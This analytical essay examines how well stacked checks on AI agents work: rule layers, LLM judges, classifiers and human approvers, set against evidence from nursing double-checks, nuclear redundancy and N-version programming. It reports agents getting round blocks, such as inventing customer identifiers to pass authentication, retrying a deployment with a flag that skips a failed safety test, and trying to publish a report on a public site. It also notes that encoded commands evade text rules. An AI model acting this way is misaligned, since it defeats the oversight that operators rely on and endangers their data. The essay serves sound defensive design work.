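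Stricter approval rules also block valid actions. In *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The check blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation, and the case went to a human agent. Reusing approvals avoids this and saves time, but it lets the check accept stale or overly broad approvals. Joos and Pradel's system remembers decisions for the rest of a run, and 2 of the 36 attacks that beat it succeeded because of a remembered approval.

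### What agents do after a refusal

Many agents try again after an action is denied. Sankar and colleagues tested small and medium-sized Qwen models on customer-service tasks. One model attempted each denied action about 1.9 times when the refusal gave no explanation, and 1.4 times when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. Across all five models, the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% with the more detailed refusals. These shares are low partly because many of the denied actions should never have been carried out.

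Claude Code also tells the agent why an action was blocked and instructs it not to work around the block. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. An overnight job can therefore end after three wrong blocks in a row. The limit may rarely matter in ordinary use, because only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto contained any denials, though Anthropic does not separate correct denials from wrong ones.

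A safer alternative works best when the operator prepares it in advance. In Santos-Grueiro's publishing tests, the instructions named a staging site as a fallback, and agents used it in 11 of 12 cases after losing permission to publish to production. Without a fallback, agents may build their own. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under strict limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early, but they ran out of time more often or finished with a wrong solution. Successful runs took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Because the limits were permanent, no retry could succeed. A check that makes occasional mistakes should cause less delay and lost work.

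The amount of lost work also depends on how much each block stops. Joos and Pradel's system wrongly denied some part of 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed. For example, a command that lists files but can't look up the owners' names may print their ID numbers instead. A guard that blocked whole calls refused 72% of the harmless ones, which left three quarters of runs without any code to submit.

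Some agents abandon work they could finish. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers found 55 runs in which a guardrail caused harmless work to be left undone. An agent's recovery may depend on the type of check. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, an LLM check using a checklist blocked 51 of 264 proposed changes, and the agent recovered in 41% of cases. It recovered every time after a rule-based check intervened, but there were only three such cases.

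An agent's most dangerous response to a block is to look for a way around it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that checks stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions on customer-service tasks, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it, and the two models in the study were small.

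Anthropic's incidents show that stronger models can do something similar. One agent retried a deployment with a flag that skipped the failed safety test. Another could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the classifier blocked it. Wrongly blocking a harmless upload could have the same effect as the failed upload, so a wrong refusal can lead an agent to propose a harmful action it would not otherwise have tried, which the stack then has to catch.

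### When blocking does the damage

Blocking or delaying an urgent action can do irreversible harm. If a password has leaked, every hour before the owner cancels it gives a thief more time to copy data. An agent that has to submit a bid by five o'clock loses its chance at the contract if approval arrives at ten past. Stopping a job halfway can be just as bad, for instance when the agent has switched off an old system but hasn't yet started the new one.

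Security repairs are particularly at risk of being blocked because they resemble attacks. Claude Code's default rules block agents from pushing code straight to the main branch or deploying to production without the usual safeguards, and an emergency fix may require both. If an unattended agent is blocked this way three times in a row, its run ends and the security hole stays open until somebody notices.

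A badly designed rule can block every task of a certain type. While turning a retailer's written policy into rules, the *NOMOS* system produced one that required agents to authenticate customers before looking them up, even though agents authenticate customers by looking them up. The system caught the mistake before the rule took effect. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on simulated applications, a policy that gave agents read-only access blocked patient registration. In a real hospital, the same denial could delay care.

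When a wrong block would do more damage than a wrong approval, the agreement rule is safer. With the error rates from the earlier example and independent errors, the veto rule would block about 49 of 1,000 legitimate emergency repairs, and the agreement rule fewer than one. But the agreement rule misses 19% of harmful actions, and an attacker can claim that anything is urgent. Where possible, the operator should give the agent a reversible emergency step that needs only one quick check, such as suspending a leaked key, and require the second check before the key is deleted.

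## Does a human approver work as the second check?

After losing his database, Crane asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. In most companies that means asking a person. A person can know things that no rule or model in the stack can access, such as that a colleague moved customer data onto a test volume last week. But people get tired of being asked, and a large experiment on agent approvals suggests they then catch very little.

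### A test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval and Claude Code's classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

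The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

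The classifier alone misses 116 commands, or 11.0%. If the tester could also veto commands, the pair would miss 110, or 10.4%. But adding the classifier to a human approver would cut misses from 86.4% to 10.4%.

The correlation between the two sets of misses, φ, is only about 0.09, but that is some 60% of the maximum possible with error rates this unequal (about 0.14). Independent testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, and maximally correlated ones would have caught none. The actual testers caught 6, so correlation removed more than half of the benefit. That benefit was small to begin with, since the pair would have missed 9.5% even with full independence.

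Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and published it in the article announcing that product as the default, so an outside replication would be valuable. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer protecting her company's database may well read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses may come from one or two commands that the classifier always allows, and the figure of 6 would be even less certain than its small size suggests.

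The experiment did not measure how often people block harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If nearly all prompts are harmless, people's false positive rate cannot be much above 3%, and it may be lower because some refusals are correct. But even a rate of 1.5% would be nearly four times the classifier's 0.4%. The experiment also had no testers working as part of a real stack, where they would know that a classifier had already allowed the command.

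Anthropic's analysis of real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may be partly due to people keeping manual approval on for riskier work.

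### How harmless requests wear people down

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. A better sign of approval fatigue is that the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may be a selection effect. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous commands at random, people who click quickly will be overrepresented among those who had seen at least 50 prompts.

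If fatigue explains even part of the decline, a person's miss rate depends on how many harmless requests the rest of the system sends them, so an operator can't treat it as a fixed number in the formulas for a stack. An oversensitive rule layer that refers its blocks to a person delays harmless work and would also make that person worse at catching harmful actions.

Another problem is that when the first check is very good, the approver rarely sees a harmful request. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is harmful and the approver reviews everything that the classifier allows. If the classifier misses 11% of harmful actions, about one in 9,000 of the requests that reach the approver is harmful. At 50 requests a day, the approver sees one every 180 working days on average.

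Many people turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had too little information because the prompt showed a command, such as one that runs a setup script, but not its effect on the files.

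*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

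*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or deadline pressure. A tool that turned repeated approvals into a standing permission could therefore permanently allow actions that someone approved while tired.

### When people do say no

The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the work as a whole, and users have a view on whether it is the right work, so many of these rejections are probably about preference rather than danger. The 39% is therefore evidence that users pay attention to plans, but not that they are good at spotting harm.

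Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that human approvers did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the approvers blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and the model about 54%. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance, but the approvers were clearly not 75 percentage points behind the model, as Anthropic's testers were.

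The conditions favoured the participants, who had practised on examples first and had only 18 requests to judge, more than a third of which deserved a refusal.

Fewer requests did not seem to make the third group more careful. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved everything one by one. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected already, but Yan compared whole designs and cannot isolate the reason.

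Anthropic still advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand, despite its own results. In March it had written that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. This fits the experiment only if a careful reviewer catches far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's results make that plausible, but Anthropic has not published any measurements of such reviewers.

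### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have used a second human check for decades, and many require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital through 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and nurses completed one for more than 93%. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, which the researchers call primed, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation.

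Where the rules required a double-check, doing one was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), though a moderate benefit remains possible. Each check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about whether independent checking works.

Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the rules made the check optional, and errors were less likely in these cases (odds ratio 0.71). A nurse who chooses to ask for a second opinion presumably wants one, and may get a more serious answer. But *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, also reports that nurses at the same hospital did more of these optional checks when they weren't doing other tasks at the same time, and having fewer distractions could itself reduce errors.

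Other research doesn't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review that shares several authors with the hospital study, found 13 studies, three of good quality. Only two of those three measured the link between double checking and errors, and one of the two found a benefit. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that good studies are lacking, but defends the judicious use of independent checks. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most studies never established whether the checks were independent.

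Fieldwork makes it clearer why so few checks are independent. In the children's units described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, the rules required two signatures, and a primed check was the easiest way to get them. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. Doctors who see too many irrelevant warnings from prescribing software also learn to override them.

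### Sagan's warning about extra guards

Adding another approver because the first is unreliable may make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a similar warning about guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after experts had called for more of them at American nuclear sites in response to the September 11 attacks. He described three ways extra guards can lower security. A new guard may be working for the attackers, and one traitor can defeat the whole force. Guards may work less hard because they expect their colleagues to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. People who feel safer because of the extra guards may also take bigger risks.

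In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and Norman suspects that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers, but he has no comparison with a craft that fewer people reviewed.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes a numerical version of Sagan's shirking argument. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are worth nothing. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two of them at 60% each reach 1 − 0.4², or 84%. That is better than one guard's 75% but below the 94% that two guards would reach without shirking. Bunn finds it more plausible that each addition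 multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, so that it never falls to zero, but he notes that no public data exist to choose between the two versions. The choice makes little difference for two guards, who reach 87% in the second version.

Two equally good reviewers who err independently do no better than one working alone if knowing about each other raises each one's miss rate from m to √m, because the chance that both miss is then √m × √m = m. For reviewers who would each miss 10% alone, the second reviewer stops helping when both miss about 32%, roughly three times as many.

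A classifier performs the same whether or not a person reviews the action after it. Under the veto rule, an approver who shirks can therefore make the human check worthless but can't raise the combined miss rate above the classifier's own 11%. Overconfidence can do more damage, because an operator who trusts the extra approval may give the agent a more powerful token or relax the classifier's rules.

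Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltrators made security decline as the guard force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence alone did not lower security, but it left so little margin that an infiltrator could easily lower it. The simulation tests whether Sagan's argument is internally consistent, not how real guards behave.

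Norman adds that the most dedicated workers defeat any safeguard that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping a locked door open with a wastebasket. Claude Code's users will recognize this behavior. Bunn gives a case in which more people clearly help, the two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons, under which nobody is ever alone with a weapon. The rule mainly protects against a malicious individual, though, so a company worried about inattentive approvers can't expect the same benefit from it.

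### Designing a better human check

An operator can start by asking people to approve far fewer actions. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that requests approval only for irreversible calls would make about 6,250 calls before it had sent 50 requests. Zhao and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to reserve mandatory double-checks for higher-risk situations.

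One survey of 89 Italian units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, appears to contradict this. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no double-check had 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the most dangerous drugs seems unlikely to be worse than checking none. More likely, units with many errors had introduced these checks in response, or units with these checks reported their errors more fully.

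The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse work from the original order and compare it with the prepared dose. The PocketOS agent had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and an approver who read a request based on that guess might well have agreed, but one who looked up the volume at Railway could have found that it held production data. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help if the information comes from the system that holds the data.

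Zhao and colleagues also advise that the second nurse not see the first one's result until she has finished. An approver who reviews only the actions a classifier has allowed already knows the classifier's verdict. Running both checks in parallel, or mixing in some actions that the classifier blocked, removes that clue. This adds little work, because the classifier blocks few harmless actions, and it gives the approver more practice at refusing. In the earlier example, full parallel review raises the share of harmful requests among those the approver sees from one in 9,000 to one in 1,000.

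A human approver can work as the second check only if someone is free to do the review. Zhao and colleagues describe a Malaysian neonatal unit that retrained its nurses and introduced a written procedure. Afterward, the share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't want to interrupt one. An American children's hospital built a two-person check of infusion pumps into a pause that its teams already took before each procedure. Compliance rose from zero to 90%, and the second person caught four pump programming errors before they reached a patient.

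## Why do separately built checks fail on the same cases?

A hospital can stop one nurse from influencing another's check by keeping them apart, but both may still miss the same error. Two checks are built independently if the people or processes that made them had no contact. They fail independently if a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other misses too. Multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both miss requires this second kind of independence. An operator can get independently built checks by hiring two teams or buying from two vendors, but software research since the 1980s shows that this does not ensure that the checks fail independently.

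### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating with each other, and a component called a voter compares the outputs. Swedish State Railways ran two such programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. The method can make a system extremely reliable only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

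In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

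Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

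Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined affected programs from both universities, so it is hard to explain the shared failures by students comparing notes. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 97. They had 94 failures in common, compared with an average of about 0.2 expected if they had failed independently.

Some of the student programmers made the same reasoning mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

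### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students rejected the finding. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment with six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

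In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the shared failures in their experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA team had not published failure rates for its six versions, so nobody could tell whether the versions failed independently.

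A NASA experiment is better evidence than either side's arguments. Its team included one of the critics, John Kelly, and used a development method close to UCLA's. The team ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The reply is partisan, but *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), also describes that assumption as untenable.

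Better testing may not prevent shared failures. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused them. They suspect that people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs. If so, a developer who never thinks of a particular harmful action by the agent will leave it out of both the rule layer and its test set.

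A second version is still useful. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 0.004%. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, though the factor would have been more than 600 if the programs had failed independently.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting again with many versions of a program because LLMs have made programs cheap to write. An operator could now have a model write a second rule layer in minutes. But two programs from one model probably have more in common than the work of students at two universities, so there is little reason to expect them to fail independently.

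### How difficulty makes misses coincide

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separately built programs should be expected to fail on the same cases. Their argument also applies to checks on agents.

One process could produce many different checks, such as all the rule layers that competent engineers might write from the same policy. For a harmful action x, let θ(x) be the share of these checks that would miss it. Actions that are harder for the process to catch have a higher θ(x). A randomly chosen check misses a randomly chosen harmful action with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all harmful actions.

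Now pick two checks separately. On a given action x, each misses with probability θ(x), and because nothing connects the two picks, both miss with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful actions gives:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is what an operator gets by multiplying the two miss rates. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs from one action to another. It is zero only if all harmful actions are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, it is positive, and two checks from the same process will on average miss together more often than the product of their miss rates.

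Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy, with a 1% chance of a miss, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the expected numbers are:

| | Actions | First check misses | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 25.09 |

Each check misses 5.9% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both checks would miss 0.35% of these actions, but the actual joint miss rate is 2.5%, about seven times as high. Of the 59 harmful actions that get past the first check, 50 are hard, so the second check misses about 43% of the 59, even though it missed only 5.9% in its own test. The correlation between the misses is φ = 0.39, close to the 0.4 assumed in the earlier examples. A third check from the same process would only halve the joint miss rate, to about 1.25%.

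Two checks can fail on the same cases without influencing each other. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, and therefore tails on the other coin too. In the same way, a miss by one check is evidence that the action is hard to judge, so the other check is more likely to miss it as well.

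Two checks can each have a low miss rate without being independent. If each misses one harmful action in 1,000, both may be missing the same unusual kind of action.

On a difficult action, a majority vote can also be worse than a single check. If 60% of the checks that a process could produce would miss the action, a majority vote among three of them misses it 64.8% of the time, and a vote among very many misses it almost always. Under the veto rule, three checks miss it only 21.6% of the time, and each added check lowers that figure. A large panel of similar LLM judges that decides by majority may therefore do worst on the actions that most need checking.

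Harmless actions also vary in how hard they are to judge. Some, such as deleting a disposable database, look more dangerous than others, so checks from the same process will tend to block the same ones. Under the veto rule, this overlap reduces false positives.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs that a process could produce. A particular pair may do better or worse, and two checks might happen to share no misses. An operator also can't observe θ directly, because that would require building many checks with the same process. The model is a reason to distrust a joint miss rate calculated by multiplying the two checks' individual rates, but an operator still has to measure the actual joint rate.

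### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that one process produces both checks, so the same actions are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the two processes to differ. Each then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

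The covariance is positive if actions that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two deliberately different checks can miss the same action less often than two independent ones would.

To see how much this could help, keep the earlier miss rates but give each check a different set of hard actions. For each check, 10% of harmful actions are hard, with a 50% chance of a miss, and all the rest carry a 1% chance. Each check still misses 5.9% overall. The joint miss rate now depends on how far the two hard sets overlap:

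| Share of each check's hard actions that are also hard for the other | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100% (same process) | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.35% |
| 0% | 0.11% |

At 10% overlap, the joint rate equals the independent one, because two unrelated sets of this size would overlap that much by chance. To do better than independence, the second check must be unusually good at the actions that are hard for the first. The 50% row shows that merely being different is not enough.

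The actions that are hard for a rule layer could plausibly be quite different from those that are hard for an LLM judge. A text rule against a deletion command may miss the same command in encoded form, while a judge that decodes it may recognize what it does. A judge might accept a persuasive reason for deleting a volume, but a fixed rule would apply regardless of the reason. But if the danger lies in a fact that neither check receives, such as what the volume contains, the action will be hard for both.

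It is unclear how often negative covariance occurs in practice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, think it may be unlikely between two versions of a program. They consider real gains more plausible from combining different methods of searching a program for faults, because one method may be strong on the faults that another tends to miss. Checks on agents seem closer to fault searching, since they too look for several kinds of danger. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that the misses of a rule layer and one LLM judge were nearly independent, but that misses were clearly correlated between judges.

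### Common causes and the beta factor

Two checks can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with the action, such as an outage at a company that runs the models for both. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta factor, β, the share of one component's failures that come from a common cause and therefore affect the other component as well. If each component fails with probability p:

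P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

The βp term covers shared failures, and the other term covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

Suppose two checks are each down 1% of the time and both fail open, meaning that a check lets every action through while it is down. If the outages are independent, both checks are down 0.01% of the time. If 10% of each check's downtime is shared (a β of 10%), shared outages take both down 0.1% of the time, and separate outages that happen to coincide add about 0.008%. The total is almost 0.11%, about 11 times the figure for independent outages. Halving each check's separate outages would reduce the total only to 0.102%, while halving the shared ones would reduce it to 0.058%.

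A reliable value for β requires failure records, which a new pair of agent checks won't have. Nuclear engineers also lack data on rare shared faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that UK practice for civil nuclear systems only allows claims that the probability of a common-cause failure is 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) or higher, however good the evidence looks.

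An operator could also use β to summarize the effect of difficulty. A β of about 0.40 reproduces the 2.5% joint miss rate in the example with easy and hard actions. But β doesn't show which actions raise the joint miss rate, and Eckhardt and Lee doubt that one correlation coefficient can describe failures that vary so much between inputs. Shared difficulty also needs a different remedy from a shared outage. Moving one judge to another provider may prevent a shared outage, but it won't help if both judges still find the same actions hard.

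### A check simple enough to be perfect

For one kind of pair, multiplication can be justified without assuming that different actions are hard for the two checks. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument from the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

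Call the complex check A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A misses a randomly chosen harmful action. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one harmful action it would miss. This is a different quantity from B's miss rate. If B is perfect, no harmful action gets past the pair. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it misses every action that A misses. This gives:

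P(both miss) ≤ p_A × p_B

Two ordinary miss rates can't be multiplied like this, because a miss by A suggests that the action is hard, which makes a miss by B more likely. But whether B is perfect doesn't depend on how hard a particular action is. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a perfect check has a θ of zero for every action, which removes the variation in difficulty that makes misses correlated.

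The argument treats p_A and p_B as known, but in practice they are estimates that may both be wrong for the same reason. For example, if A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both checks. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that such a common fault exists, and assume that the whole system fails if it does. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C.

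Suppose an LLM judge misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions and the operator sees a 5% chance that the rule layer has a flaw. If the two checks have no faults in common, the chance that both miss a harmful action is at most 0.5%. This bound reflects the operator's uncertainty about whether the rule has a flaw, and it doesn't predict the share of harmful actions that will get through. That share is zero if the rule is perfect and may be as high as 10% if it has a flaw. A single miss in testing shows that the rule has a flaw, and the bound returns to 10% until the operator replaces the rule.

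A perfect rule would have to stop every action of the kind it covers, whatever the wording and whichever route the action takes. Lists of text patterns are poor candidates. The rule layer that Yang tested has 174 of them and still missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from outside its usual domain. A rule that checks the action's effect at the resource itself is a better candidate. For example, a hosting company could refuse every request to delete a volume marked as production, whichever program or token is used. Such a rule may be short enough to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby consider a p_B between 1% and 0.01% credible for channels verified to a high standard, but an ordinary hand-written rule hardly deserves that much confidence.

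Even a proof that a check meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes the real danger. A rule that blocks every transfer above $500 can work exactly as specified and still let an agent empty an account in payments of $499. The rule would also need to limit the running total. The volume rule has the same weakness, since it protects production data only if somebody has marked the right volumes.

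A badly chosen condition can also cause harmful false positives. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were recovering from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. Monitoring software had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, treated them as faulty data and triggered a reset. The plane was in fact rolling that fast, and the monitor had worked as its designers specified. Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate the claim that a monitor never raises a false alarm from the claim that it never misses a failure. A rule that blocked every action would meet the second claim but be unusable.

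Finally, the bound applies only to the kinds of harm the rule covers, and simple rules tend to cover few. Suppose the rule in the example covers 60% of harmful actions and the judge misses 10% of every kind. The bound is then 0.5% for the covered actions and 10% for the rest, or 4.3% overall. Extending the rule to 80% of harmful actions, with the same 5% chance of a flaw, would lower the overall bound to 2.4%, while proving the original rule flawless would lower it only to 4%.

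## How independent are the automated checks now used on AI agents?

In theory, two checks of the same kind will tend to miss the same harmful actions, and two different kinds may do better. Yang's October 2026 preprint tests this on agent actions, with one rule layer and four LLM judges. Several studies of correlated errors between language models are also relevant to the judges, although most of them use questions and texts instead of actions. None of them includes a rule layer, so the evidence that a rule layer and a judge fail separately comes almost entirely from Yang's preprint.

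### Four judges and a rule layer

Yang used 1,119 written agent actions from three collections. According to their labels, a check should block 560 of them and allow 379. The other 180 call for a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates.

The rule layer is the default set of 174 text patterns in AgentTrust, which Yang also wrote to check agents' actions. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge saw the tool, the command and its parameters, but not the written description, which often reveals the label. All five checks could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the action to a person.

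Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, about six actions (1.1%) would have got past both, but 29 (5.2%) did. The rule layer missed more than either judge, 75 actions (13.4%), but only seven (1.3%) got past both the rules and Opus, close to the eight expected if their misses were independent. As a second check alongside Opus, Haiku would have stopped 30 of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, and the rule layer would have stopped 52.

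### Counting equivalent layers

Joint miss rates are hard to compare between stacks because they also depend on how good each check is. Yang therefore converts them into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two checks. The formula gives n, the number of independent checks, each missing a share g of harmful actions, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = 1.32, so the second judge adds about as much as a third of an independent check. For the rule layer and Opus, n is 2.06, slightly above 2 because they both missed the same action a little less often than independence predicts.

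If two checks have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same actions, n is 1. If the rates differ, n stays above 1 even when the weaker check misses everything the better one misses. Suppose one check misses 50% of harmful actions, including all of the 5% that another check misses. The joint miss rate is then 5%, so the weaker check contributes nothing, but n is 1.62. Yang calls the lowest possible n for a given pair of miss rates the floor and reports it next to each reading.

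The counts so far treat "review" as a catch. Yang's strict count treats it as a miss, because nobody has stopped the action yet:

| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges | 35–53 | 1.22–1.32 | 1.05–1.15 |
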